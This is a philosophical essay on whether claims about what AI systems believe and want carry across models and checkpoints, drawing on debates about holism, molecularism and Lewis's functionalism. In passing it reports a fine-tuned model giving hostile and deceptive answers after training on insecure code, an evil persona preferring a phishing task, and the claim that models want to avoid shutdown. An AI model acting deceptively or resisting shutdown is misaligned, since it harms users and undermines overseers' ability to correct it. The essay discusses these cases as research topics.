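# Whether claims about what AI systems believe and want hold across models and checkpoints

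## What it means to say that different AI systems share a belief or a goal

People often describe what AI systems believe and want, and many of these descriptions cover more than one system. "Language models believe that Paris is in France" is a claim about many models, which different companies built from different data. "This model still wants to be helpful after further training" is a claim about one model before and after its developer changed it. Anyone who makes either claim assumes that systems that differ internally can share a belief or goal. This assumption matters because nobody can test every model, and people routinely draw conclusions about one model from tests of another.

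The relevant internal difference between these systems is in their weights. A language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the weights get their values. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples of prompts and good answers, and on responses that people have ranked. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Models from separate training runs have quite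 different weights. Checkpoints of one model also differ, but perhaps only slightly, since the later one developed from the earlier.

### Attitudes and their contents

Most philosophers classify belief and desire as propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2002) gives the usual formula, "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude, and P is a proposition, the kind of thing a complete sentence expresses. In "Roshini believes that snow is white", Roshini is the subject, believing is the attitude, and the proposition is that snow is white.

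A system's attitude, such as belief or desire, can vary independently of the content it represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that represents an earthquake or a war, which it might believe has happened or might have as a goal. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify the content, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active may represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

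The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts attitudes by their direction of fit. Believing, suspecting and expecting have a mind-to-world direction, so a belief that does not match the world is wrong. Desiring, wishing and hoping have a world-to-mind direction, so a desire that does not match the world is unsatisfied rather than wrong. Two systems therefore share a belief only if both believe the same proposition. If one system believes that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, and another has the goal that banks often do so, their attitudes have the same content, but the systems share neither a belief nor a goal.

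What two models need in order to believe the same proposition depends on what propositions are. On one standard view, which Chalmers sets out, a proposition is a structure made of concepts, so two models could share the belief that Paris is in France only if both had the concepts *Paris* and *France*. On another view, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be in which the sentence is true. Two models would then share the belief if they ruled out the same possibilities, even if they used different concepts.

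Attitudes also differ in whether they are active at a given moment. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. This belief is dispositional, meaning that the person holds it even when not thinking about it. When the same person looks at a results table and judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the judgement is occurrent, an event in the person's thinking at that time. Chalmers suggests that in neural networks, occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations, the numbers that a network computes from a particular input, and dispositional attitudes in the weights, which stay fixed from one input to the next.

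A checkpoint consists of weights and contains no activations. The claim that a model still wants to be helpful after further training is therefore about a dispositional goal. Testing it requires running both checkpoints on some input and looking at what becomes active or what they write. This test is indirect because what a system does on one occasion may not match its dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. In his view, the person's occurrent judgement does not match their dispositional belief. Similarly, when a model tells a user that it wants to be helpful, that statement could fail to match its dispositional goals.

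Some beliefs don't fit neatly into either half of Chalmers's division. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the example of a model that refers to a personal detail the user mentioned much earlier in the conversation. The detail is stored in the transcript and in cached values that the network computed from the earlier words, not in the weights, which haven't changed since the user mentioned it. If this is a belief, it belongs to one conversation, and no checkpoint will contain it.

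### Whether AI systems have attitudes at all

Many philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their outputs literal meaning. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats what chatbots write as meaningful only within a game of make-believe. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), however, argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have both.

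The question about sharing doesn't require settling this dispute, because it is conditional. If AI systems have beliefs and goals, or states that play the same role, can the same one occur in systems with different weights, and when should anyone expect it to? Chalmers has terms for states that play this role. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly has a state that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and a goal of 70, and he counts these as "generalized" propositional attitudes. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* also uses the terms quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The words "belief" and "goal" can cover all of these. A sceptic about machine minds still has to say whether two models that both place Paris in France are in the same state, whatever that state is called.

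### What has the belief or goal

The subject, S in the formula, is easy to identify when it is Roshini. With AI systems there are several candidates, and "the same system" means something different for each. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 post that presents a paper on how AI systems model themselves, warns that human concepts such as self and agent often fit these systems badly and need careful translation.

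| Candidate | What makes it one system | After further training | When another model takes over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | Identical weights, on any hardware | A new system | A new system |
| Lineage of checkpoints | Descent through training | The same system, altered | A new system, unless both models belong to the lineage |
| Model family | The developer's grouping | The same, while the developer keeps the grouping | The same, if both models are members |
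| Conversation, as one model's run | One model working through one transcript | A new system | A new system |
| Conversation, as a thread | Each stage takes over the context of the last | The same system, if the conversation continues | The same system |
| Character | A recognisable profile of beliefs, values and traits | The same, if the profile survives | The same, if the new model keeps up the profile |

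In the strict sense, a model is an architecture together with its weights, and changing any weight yields another model. Chalmers rejects the model in this sense as the subject of beliefs and desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he does so because it is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation, and because its behaviour varies so much with the context that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved at a particular point in training. If each checkpoint is a separate subject, then "this model still wants to be helpful" is a claim about two subjects, and "still" is misleading. The sentence makes better sense if "this model" refers to the whole lineage of checkpoints, which can keep or lose a goal. A model family is a looser grouping whose members may differ in size and may come from separate training runs, so a claim about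 what a family believes is closer to a claim about a species than to one about an individual animal.

Hardware is a poor candidate for the subject that holds a belief or goal, because one server may handle many conversations at once and a single conversation may pass through servers in several cities. Chalmers therefore favours the conversation, and ties the subject to a thread that can continue even when the provider switches models halfway. Beckmann and Butlin argue instead that a conversation switched in this way has had two minds in succession. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results that only its own weights can use, so a new model has to read the transcript from the beginning and compute its own. In their example, a model writing a rhyming couplet has already settled on "rabbit" as the last word when it begins the line. If another model takes over after two words,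 it has the words but not the plan, and may well end the line on "habit". But they allow that a new model could, in principle, rebuild states with very similar content in an encoding that the old model could not have read. If so, a difference in encoding does not by itself show a difference in content.

The last candidate for what holds a belief or goal is the character that the model plays. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards the persisting companion in a chat as an illusion because each step is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre. They answer that the character arises from the interaction between the user and whatever models produce the replies, so its beliefs and desires can persist even when several models take part. They assume that a system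 has the mental states that best predict its behaviour, and they claim only that their conclusion is plausible.

*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) points out that the same character may occur in different bearers, such as different sets of weights, and that one bearer may survive a change of character. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, so its character had changed although its lineage was the same. They also cite work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it prefers a task. For the task of writing a phishing email, activation along this direction was weak when the model played its usual assistant and strong when it played an evil character. If this holds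 generally, the claim "this model wants to be helpful" is incomplete without naming the character the model is playing.

The problem of sameness remains whichever subject we choose from this list. If each set of weights is a subject, two subjects must have the same goal. If the subject is a lineage or a thread, one subject must keep its goal while its weights change. In both cases, a state that depends on one set of weights must have the same content as a state that depends on another.

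### Sameness of content and evidence from one system to another

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The question of content is whether "believes that p" or "wants that p" ascribes the same kind of state to two different systems. The question of evidence is whether finding a belief or goal in one system is a good reason to expect it in another.

Suppose a laboratory writes documents saying that an invented bridge opened in 1931, and fine-tunes a model on them until it believes this. Another model could have the same belief if someone trained it on the same documents. But finding the belief in the laboratory's model gives no reason to expect it in a model whose developer never saw the documents.

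Suppose that one developer trains a model only on British newspapers and another trains a model only on American ones, and both models affirm the sentence "Football is more popular than rugby". A researcher who had seen the British model affirm it, and who knew how newspapers in both countries write about sport, could have predicted with some confidence that the American model would too. Yet the models have different beliefs, one about soccer and the other about American football. The British result helps the researcher predict whether the American model will affirm the sentence and behave accordingly, but it does not show that the two models share a belief.

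When two people use "football" for different sports, the confusion is easy to see, and they can fix it by choosing more specific words. Holism is the view that the content of each belief depends on the believer's whole system of beliefs. If holism is true, every comparison between models may have the same problem, and more specific words wouldn't fix it.

Even when models' beliefs have the same content, a general claim about them may be true only by accident. Suppose every language model now in use believes that a certain minor novelist was born in Leeds, but for different reasons. One developer's data contained a misprint, for example, while another's model confused two writers. The generalisation would be true of all existing models but useless for predicting what the next one will believe. By contrast, there is a reason to expect future models to believe that Paris is in France. Text from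 the web states or presupposes this a vast number of times, and a network that has to predict such text will do better if it has learned the fact.

A careful generalisation about what AI systems believe or want states the conditions under which it holds. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can answer some questions about a model from its architecture, learning objective and training data before anyone trains it, but cannot reliably foresee everything it will be able to do. "Models that learned from broad collections of web text believe that Paris is in France" is a safer claim than the same claim about all language models. The claim that models want to be helpful needs more care. A base model gives little ground for ascribing a stable wish to help, so the claim can cover at most models that developers have fine-tuned to be helpful, and it must exclude any that were later trained on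 data such as insecure code.

Loi calls a pattern "projectible" if it supports expectations about new cases, and he contrasts this with the mere return of familiar phrases. A model may call one point after another "load-bearing" without any wider disposition behind the habit. To distinguish a projectible pattern from repeated phrasing, he proposes removing the brand name and the stock phrases, then checking whether people still recognise the pattern in unfamiliar tasks. He does not claim that anyone has yet shown that they do. Goals need a similar check. If a later checkpoint still opens its replies with an offer of help, that is weak evidence that it wants to be helpful. Stronger evidence would be that it still chooses the more useful course in tasks unlike those in its training, where it has no such phrase to copy.

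## The argument that no two models share a belief

If holism is true, learning one new fact might change the content of all a model's beliefs and goals, and two checkpoints would hardly ever share a belief or goal. Philosophers developed this argument about people, and few accept its conclusion, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

### Holism, molecularism and atomism

Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, distinguishes theories of content by how much of a person's web of beliefs helps fix the content of each belief. Under holism, a belief's content depends on its place in the whole web that makes up a theory, and some holists extend the web to everything the person believes. Under molecularism, the content depends on a relatively small part of the web, which people with very different theories can share. A molecularist might say that to have the concept *chase* is to connect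 it with trying to catch. Two people who made that connection would share the concept however much they disagreed about dogs or police work. Under atomism, content does not depend on the web at all. Jerry Fodor, an atomist, accepts that there could be a mind with only one belief.

Two models might both affirm "Paris is in France". A holist would say that the content of each model's belief depends on everything that model believes, including its beliefs about unrelated subjects. A molecularist might ask only whether both models treat Paris as a city and France as a country. An atomist would ask whether each model has internal states that stand in the right relation to Paris and to France, whatever else the model believes.

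*Is Content Holism Incoherent?* (Ludwig 1993) gives the strictest definition of holism. It defines content holism as the view that every thinker has very many thoughts of a given kind, such as beliefs, and that the content of each depends in part on the content of *every* other. People often use the word for weaker claims, such as the molecularist claim that nobody can have beliefs about giraffes without some beliefs about animals.

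Holism also doesn't follow from the way an interpreter works out what someone believes, which is to look for the overall account that best fits all the evidence. Ludwig points out that scientists assess every theory this way, including theories about comets, and it doesn't follow that the nature of one comet depends on the others. Similarly, a researcher may use a model's answers on many subjects to decide what it believes about one of them, but that doesn't show that the model's beliefs depend on one another for their content.

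### Why some philosophers accept holism

One argument for holism begins with how people test claims. An experimenter who puts a thermometer into a liquid relies on assumptions about the thermometer's materials and calibration, the absence of disturbing forces and the laws of physics. If the reading differs from the prediction, the experimenter can give up the prediction or any of these assumptions. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine concluded that experience confirms or refutes only a body of theory, never a single statement about the world. This view is called confirmation holism, and by itself it concerns evidence rather than content.

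The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active from about 1915, held that the meaning of a sentence consists in the conditions that would confirm or disconfirm it. On this theory, if no sentence has such conditions by itself, then no sentence has a meaning by itself. But this theory of meaning has fared badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), philosophers who tried to analyse statements about objects or minds into statements about experience kept running into counterexamples. Scientists also often change their tests for something without changing what they mean by the word for it.

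Another argument starts from functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects. In Block's example, believing you will win the lottery differs from wanting to win it because only the belief leads you to test-drive a Ferrari. Many functionalists define the content of a thought in the same way, giving most weight to its inferential role, which is what the thought follows from and what follows from it. This theory is tempting to apply to language models because much of what a model does with a sentence is produce more sentences.

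However, inferential roles extend through chains of connected concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* traces one from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". Block shows how a trivial difference could spread through a whole mind. If one person in pain says "damn" and another says "darn", a functional theory of the whole mind has to count the difference, since someone might have a policy of saying one word and not the other. The two people then have functionally different pains, different desires to avoid pain, and different beliefs connected with those desires. A molecularist will want coarser categories, but must say which causes and effects count. Block reports that after years of discussion nobody had even proposed a functional property that all pains have and nothing else has.

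A third argument comes from the difficulty of drawing a line like this. It relies on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. "Pediatricians are doctors" is analytic because its truth depends only on what its words mean. "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic because its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have. A molecularist could use this distinction to say that only analytic inferences fix content. The inference from "pediatrician" to "doctor" would then help fix the content of "pediatrician", but the inference to "rich" would not.

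Quine doubted that the analytic-synthetic distinction explains anything. He asked what separates a supposedly analytic truth from a very firmly held belief, such as that there have been black dogs. Appealing to definitions doesn't answer his question, because scientists revise definitions. If Newton had defined force as mass times acceleration, physicists would still have had to judge that definition by the success of the surrounding theory. Einstein's work led them to revise the definition of kinetic energy.

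The philosophers Fodor and Lepore set out the argument that holists build on these doubts in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*. The argument is that some of an expression's inferential relations help constitute its meaning, and no principled distinction separates those that do from those that don't, so all of them do.

Block calls this reasoning fallacious. A bald man can have some hairs, and there is no principled cutoff for how many, but nobody concludes that everyone is bald. Similarly, a model could lose its belief about who is mayor of Paris and keep the concept *Paris*, even if no one can say exactly how many such beliefs it could lose. Fodor and Lepore concede that the argument is a slippery slope, and that such arguments are notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions.

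Holists and molecularists share a further difficulty. If only analytic inferences fix meaning, and no inference is analytic, then no inference fixes meaning. Fodor and Lepore develop a related objection from the way phrases get their meanings from their parts. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from its two words and the grammar that joins them, but its total inferential role apparently does not. For example, someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous infers "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or from "cow". Only analytic inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal", combine in the way that meanings do. So if there is a principled way to distinguish analytic inferences from the rest, the holist is wrong to deny it, and if there isn't, meaning cannot be inferential role at all.

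Holists can answer the point about phrases by counting "dangerous if brown" as part of the inferential role of "cow", so that the phrase "brown cow" inherits the inference from its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Block with this reply, using the example of pet fish and how little they weigh. Anyone who leaves "dangerous if brown" out of the role of "cow" has already assumed that only some inferences matter, which holists deny. The objection therefore gives holists little reason to abandon their view, though it shows how much they must include in the content of a simple word.

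### The argument against laws about particular beliefs

Many psychologists and philosophers hope for laws that mention what people believe. Block's example is that the belief that one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenalin. In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore argue that holism would make such laws impossible.

1. The content of a belief depends on its total role, meaning all of its relations to the thinker's other beliefs.
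2. The total roles of beliefs never match between two thinkers, or in one thinker at two times.
3. So no two thinkers share a belief, and no thinker keeps a belief while others change.
4. A law about a specific belief covers only those who have that belief.
5. So no law about a specific belief has more than one instance.

Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, discuss an example in which two people both say that Maria Callas was a better singer than Renata Tebaldi, but only one of them treats Robert J. Lurtsema's opinion as relevant to the question. On Fodor's account of holism, this small difference alone gives their two beliefs different contents. He allows that two people might share a belief by accident, but a law can't be based on accidental matches.

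Ludwig states the result in terms of sets, where Q(t) is the set of all a person's thoughts at time t. If content holism is true, Q(t) and Q(t′) can share a thought only if Q(t) = Q(t′). A person who believes that p and then comes to believe that q would therefore no longer believe that p. Nobody could change their mind, either. A laboratory might train a model to believe that a fictional bridge opened in 1931, and later train it to deny this. If every change in belief changes the content of every belief, there is no single proposition that the model first believed and then denied.

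Fodor and Lepore take these consequences as a reason to reject holism. They think it is obvious that people share beliefs, disagree and change their minds, so a theory of content that rules this out must be false. According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor opposed holism because he thought that psychological explanation depends on laws and that holism leads to relativism, which he found deeply offensive. He and Lepore lean towards theories on which "dog" means *dog* because of some connection between the word and the animal.

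The argument is weaker as a refutation of holism for AI systems than for people. People successfully predict what others will do from their beliefs many times a day. For example, if a thirsty person believes that there is a glass of water in front of them, they will probably drink from it. Such successes are good evidence that people share beliefs. Whether beliefs generalise across AI models is still disputed, so we cannot refute holism by assuming that they do. But holism is meant as a theory of content in general. If the human case refutes it, holists can still apply it to machines only if they show that machine beliefs have a different kind of content.

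The claim that total roles never match is also less secure for AI systems. No two people have the same beliefs, but a company can run thousands of copies of a single set of weights, and these copies all start a conversation with the same dispositions. A law could therefore cover all of them at that point. The copies diverge once users type different things, because a conversation can add beliefs that the weights don't contain. If Fodor's version of holism is right, two copies share no beliefs once their users have told them different names.

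The argument does not apply to laws that mention no particular belief, such as a law about whatever goal an agent happens to have. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, concedes that the problems are real in principle but argues that holism avoids them in practice. A more basic problem is that step 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. Those premises show that the things on which content depends always differ, while step 3 is the claim that the contents differ too. To reach step 3, the holist needs a further premise that any change in total role changes the content.

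### Whether every change in role changes the content

In *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, Jackman (1999) calls this further premise the instability thesis and argues that a holist need not accept it. He compares content to a student's final grade, which depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework. Two students with different marks can still get the same grade, and one more point on a quiz usually makes no difference. If every average from 70 to 79 earns a B, then 72 and 78 both earn one, so the function from marks to grades is many-to-one. Instability would follow only if the function from beliefs to contents were one-to-one, so that each total set of beliefs had its own contents. Jackman calls holists who accept a one-to-one function radical and those who accept a many-to-one function moderate.

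He draws on a principle of charity from the philosophers N. L. Wilson and Donald Davidson to show how a many-to-one function could work. An interpreter collects all the sentences a speaker holds true, then assigns to each word the objects that make the most of those sentences true, giving extra weight to beliefs that are central to the speaker's thinking. Suppose Peter believes that elephants are afraid of mice, and Mary does not. Elephants are still the animals that make most of each person's "elephant" sentences true. Peter and Mary therefore mean the same thing by the word, and they really disagree about whether elephants fear mice.

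The extra weight for central beliefs matters when someone makes systematic mistakes. If a man calls salamanders "lizards", an interpreter could make those remarks true by taking his word "lizard" to include salamanders. But then his more deeply held belief that lizards are reptiles would be false, as would his assumption that he uses the word as zoologists do. It is more charitable to conclude that he is wrong about salamanders.

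On this account, when a model learns who the new mayor of Paris is, only one small input to the content of its beliefs changes. Paris is still the city that makes most of the model's "Paris" sentences true, so the model's belief that Paris is in France keeps its content, even though that content depends on everything the model believes.

The contents that stay the same in Jackman's account are references and truth conditions, which may be too coarse to capture everything about a belief. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but someone can deny that they are the same thing without contradicting themselves. Jackman acknowledges this problem and leaves it open. His argument also doesn't show that radical holism is false. If a philosopher identifies content with total inferential role, any change in the role is a change in content. Jackman shows that the instability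 comes from that identification, not from holism as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar conclusion about arguments that support holism only by attacking its rivals. Such arguments show at most that the determinants of meaning are interconnected, and establishing holism would also require a positive account of meaning.

Few philosophers, if any, defend the radical view. Jones and colleagues, who include Stich, call Fodor's holist a straw man. They deny that Stich, the holist Fodor quotes at greatest length, ever held that a single difference in belief changes content. Ludwig thinks Stich is the most likely exception, because his 1983 book makes content depend "more or less holistically" on the believer's entire network of related beliefs, but Ludwig agrees that the passage doesn't commit Stich to the extreme version. Jackman observes, however, that holism's defenders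 are as likely as its critics to assume that it makes content unstable. Many defenders accept that contents change constantly but reply that they remain similar.

Brigandt (2004), in *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change*, separates holism about what determines a concept from holism about when two people have the same one. All the inferences a person makes with a word may help determine which concept they have, but two people can still have the same concept if their inferences are similar enough overall. He adds that how similar they must be depends on the purpose of the comparison. His main example comes from the history of genetics.

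Some early geneticists thought that a gene was a definite part of a chromosome, and others thought that it was a physiological state of the cell. A philosopher who wants to explain how molecular genetics improved on their work can ignore this disagreement and ascribe one concept of the gene to all of them, since they all used genes to explain patterns of inheritance. A historian who wants to know why they chose different experiments needs to ascribe several concepts, because their views about what a gene was help to explain those choices. Brigandt insists that there is a definite answer to whether two people share a concept once the purpose of ascribing it is clear, so his view isn't scepticism about meaning.

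Applied to AI, this would mean that two models could share the concept *helpful* for one study and not for another. Their different views about when refusing is helpful would matter in a study of how models respond to dangerous requests, but could be ignored in a study of which models try to answer questions at all. But a researcher could choose the grouping after seeing the results, and so make almost any generalisation come out true. Brigandt accepts that no rule set in advance determines how to group concepts in a particular case. It would be safer for researchers comparing models to state which differences matter before running the tests.

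### Whether radical holism contradicts itself

Ludwig objects that radical holism is self-contradictory as well as implausible. His argument depends on a rule for counting beliefs. John's belief that p and his belief that q are two beliefs only if he could have had at least one without the other. The rule allows one belief to require the other, as long as the requirement isn't mutual. Perhaps nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that something is an animal, but these are still two beliefs, because someone can believe that something is an animal and have no beliefs about giraffes.

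If radical holism is true, no belief can keep its content when any other belief changes. So John could not have had either of his two beliefs without the other, and by the counting rule they are one belief. The same reasoning applies to every pair of his beliefs, so John has only one belief, but holism also requires every believer to have very many.

Holists often picture beliefs as nodes in a network, and they might reply that they can tell the nodes apart without mentioning content. This seems possible in a neural network, where researchers can distinguish two activation patterns before they know what either represents. Ludwig answers that a difference between physical patterns is not by itself a difference between beliefs. Two patterns might together carry one belief, or none. Holists could instead distinguish beliefs by their causal roles, but the same counting rule would apply to roles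 fine enough to match contents, and the contradiction would return.

The counting rule is the weakest part of the argument. Nothing can have a left half without a right half, but these are two halves. Ludwig could reply that people tell the halves apart by their position, and that holists have nothing comparable for beliefs. That reply would require holists to find a way to tell beliefs apart, but it wouldn't show that they can't. Moderate holists can accept the rule anyway, because they allow a thinker to gain or lose a belief without any change in the content of the rest. On their view, John can have one belief without the other.

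### Two checkpoints one training step apart

A single training step usually changes nearly all of a model's weights slightly. The holist cares whether the step also changes how the model's beliefs bear on one another, because a change in weights does not by itself change any belief's role. For example, a developer could swap two units in a layer, together with all their connections, and the network would still compute exactly the same outputs.

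Under radical holism, whether a belief survives a training step depends on what counts as an inferential link. Fodor and Lepore describe a theory by the philosopher Hartry Field in which a thought's role consists of the probabilities the thinker would give it, assuming each other thought in turn. If a model's links are probabilities of this sort, an ordinary training step will change many of them slightly, perhaps from 0.9312 to 0.9313. Radical holism then implies that no belief survives even one step. A model saved 100,000 times during training would have had 100,000 different beliefs that it expressed as "Paris is in France". If a link is instead something a model either has or lacks, such as a readiness to infer "Paris is in Europe", most single steps might leave all the links unchanged.

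A longer period of retraining gives more links a chance to change. Suppose that a belief has 1,000 inferential links, and that each has a probability of 0.99 of surviving, independently of the others. The probability that all of them survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The later checkpoint is therefore very unlikely to have a belief with exactly the same role, even though 99 per cent of the links can be expected to survive.

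The numbers are invented, and small changes to them make a large difference. The table gives the probability that every link the content depends on will survive.

| Links that fix the content | Each link survives with probability 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The top row shows why molecularists have less trouble with retraining. If only 10 links fix the content and each survives with probability 0.99, the content has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

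The calculation also assumes that links survive or fail independently. This is doubtful for a neural network, because the same weights contribute to many inferences, so one change could disrupt a whole group of links. In the extreme case, all 1,000 links survive or fail together, and the whole role has the same 0.99 chance of surviving as each link. A 0.99 chance for each link is therefore compatible with a belief that almost never survives and with one that almost always does. Researchers would have to measure how often links change together to find out which is closer to the truth.

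The holist's argument depends most on the assumption that losing a single link changes a belief's content. If the links are independent, retraining would remove about 10 of the 1,000 on average, and the chance of losing more than 50 is far below one in a billion. So if a belief kept its content as long as 950 links survived, retraining once would almost never change that content. Such a threshold is in the spirit of David Lewis's suggestion that fitting most of a role is enough. The radical and the moderate holist can therefore agree on every fact about how the model changed and still disagree about whether it kept its belief.

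Moderate holism doesn't guarantee that a belief will last through many rounds of training. If each round left a link intact with probability 0.99 and nothing restored the lost ones, only about 37 per cent of the original links would remain after 100 rounds. There may be no single round that stands out as the one in which the belief changed. Jones and colleagues compare beliefs to species. The further back we trace the ancestors of today's echidnas, the less they resemble echidnas, but there is no well-motivated point at which to stop calling them echidnas. Biologists still find the category useful because its central cases are clear. If beliefs are like this, a test on one checkpoint supports claims about what checkpoints close to it in training believe. As checkpoints get further apart, it may become unclear whether they still share the belief.

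## Generalisations that a holist can keep

Jackman's moderate holist can say that two checkpoints share a belief even though many of their other beliefs differ. Other holists accept that small changes in belief often change content, but they can still keep some generalisations in several ways. Each way preserves different generalisations, so a holist who wants to predict what AI systems will do must choose carefully among them.

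### Laws about any goal

Many candidate laws in psychology generalise about the contents of beliefs and desires without naming specific ones. Block's example is that, for any goal *g* and action *a*, someone who wants *g* and believes that *a* is necessary for *g* will try to do *a*. This law would cover both a model that wants to win a chess game and believes it must move its king, and a model that wants a program to pass its tests and believes it must rewrite a function. The two models need not share a goal, because the law requires only that, within each model, the goal it wants is the same as the goal its belief is about.

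"Models want to avoid shutdown" ascribes one specific goal to many systems, which radical holism doesn't allow. The quantified law can't replace this claim, either. One could argue that a model with almost any goal will try to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it stops running. But this argument works only if models believe that they must stay on to get whatever they want. That premise specifies what models believe, even though it leaves their goals open, so a radical holist has to reject it too.

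Block suggests that holists could deny that claims about specific contents are laws. He compares such claims to the claim that large slippery rocks on mountaintops can damage cars on the roads below. Physics has laws about mass and force but not about rocks and cars. People who build mountain roads still need the claim, which is useful because there are many such rocks. But if radical holism is true, hardly any two models have the same desire to avoid shutdown, so the claim that models want to avoid shutdown is not even a useful rule of thumb.

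The quantified law is also hard to apply to a particular model. To predict that a model will rewrite a function, a researcher must first say what the model wants, and if radical holism is true, none of the researcher's phrases has quite the same content as the model's goal. The researcher could avoid the problem by ignoring content. Block compares holistic mental states to the total states of a computer, which include the contents of every register and every cell on the hard disk. Such a state occurs rarely and briefly, but exact laws determine which state follows it. Similarly, anyone with a network's weights and input can calculate its activations without deciding what it believes, but that calculation doesn't apply to a network with different weights.

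Block concludes that holists will have to combine exact laws like these with coarser accounts of how systems work, which aren't laws. Most of what people want to know about AI systems in general belongs to the coarser accounts.

### Fitting most of a role

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) treats everyday psychology as a theory made up of platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states. His platitudes about belief are quantified, like Block's law. He thinks of belief as one relation between people and propositions, much as centigrade temperature is one relation between objects and numbers.

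To show how a theory can define its terms, Lewis imagines a detective who tells a story about what X, Y and Z each did when they conspired to murder Mr Body. The listeners know nothing else about them. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z. Lewis similarly defines pain as whatever state has the causes and effects that common-sense platitudes assign to it.

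Suppose the detective has made one mistake, and Y went to the attic at 11:37 rather than 11:17. Strictly, the story is now true of nobody, but Peacock is still Y. Lewis allows for such mistakes by requiring a state to fit only most of the platitudes. Block illustrates this with three inferences that are closely linked to the meaning of "if". A relation counts as *if* when it satisfies at least two of them.

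The belief with 1,000 inferential links can have a threshold of this kind, such as needing at least 900 of them for a state to count as that belief. If each link again has an independent 0.99 chance of surviving a round of retraining, the chance that the round destroys the belief is less than one in 10⁶⁰. So this reply saves the claim that, after an update, a model still believes that Paris is in France. It can also cover models from separate training runs, if their states fit the role closely enough. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, says that there may soon be artificial intelligences in which states very different from those of a human nervous system play the familiar roles.

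Lewis defines all the states together, so the holist need not show that each belief has kept its content before counting links. The link from "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Europe" survives only if the second belief has kept its content, but a researcher could consider both questions at once by looking for the assignment of a model's states to places in the network of roles that preserves the most links. The model's text input and output would limit the possible assignments.

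A holist can no longer be confident that a model with a given belief will make any particular inference from it. If "Nobody crossed the bridge in 1920" is one of the 1,000 things that follow from the belief that a bridge opened in 1931, a model could fail to infer it and still have the belief by the 900-link standard. Two models could also each have 900 of the links but share only 800, if each lacked a different 100.

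Block warns that several states are more likely to fit a looser definition. For example, a model that learned about the invented bridge from a laboratory's documents might have one state representing that the bridge opened in 1931 and another representing that the documents give that date. Both could lead the model to answer "1931" and to work out the bridge's age, and they might differ only when someone asks whether the documents are reliable. If they differ in fewer than 100 links, both could count as the belief about the bridge, although one is a belief about the documents.

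Lewis gives the name to the state that fits best, which helps unless states tie for best fit. In 1972 he thought that a tie would leave the name without a referent, but in *Reduction of Mind* he leans towards calling the name ambiguous. *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper on Lewis's theory, argues that the theory has to deal with very large populations, and that a problem of this kind arises when it does.

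Lewis also doubts that each belief must be a separate state. *Reduction of Mind* compares a believer's mind to a map. A map can show that one suburb is east of another, but no part of it shows only that. Lewis thinks that a neural network may be even less like a page of separate sentences than a map is. If so, the 900-link test should apply to a model's whole system of beliefs. Two models would both believe that Paris is in France if this is true according to each model's system, even if neither contains a separate state that is this belief.

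### Separating reference from inferential role

Two-factor theories divide content into wide content, which includes reference and truth conditions and depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and narrow content, which depends only on what goes on inside the thinker. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example shows the difference. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that a different chemical, XYZ, replaces water. A person on Earth who says "Water contains hydrogen" is right, but an internally identical twin who says the same thing on Twin Earth is wrong, because the twin is talking about XYZ. Their beliefs differ in wide content but share narrow content.

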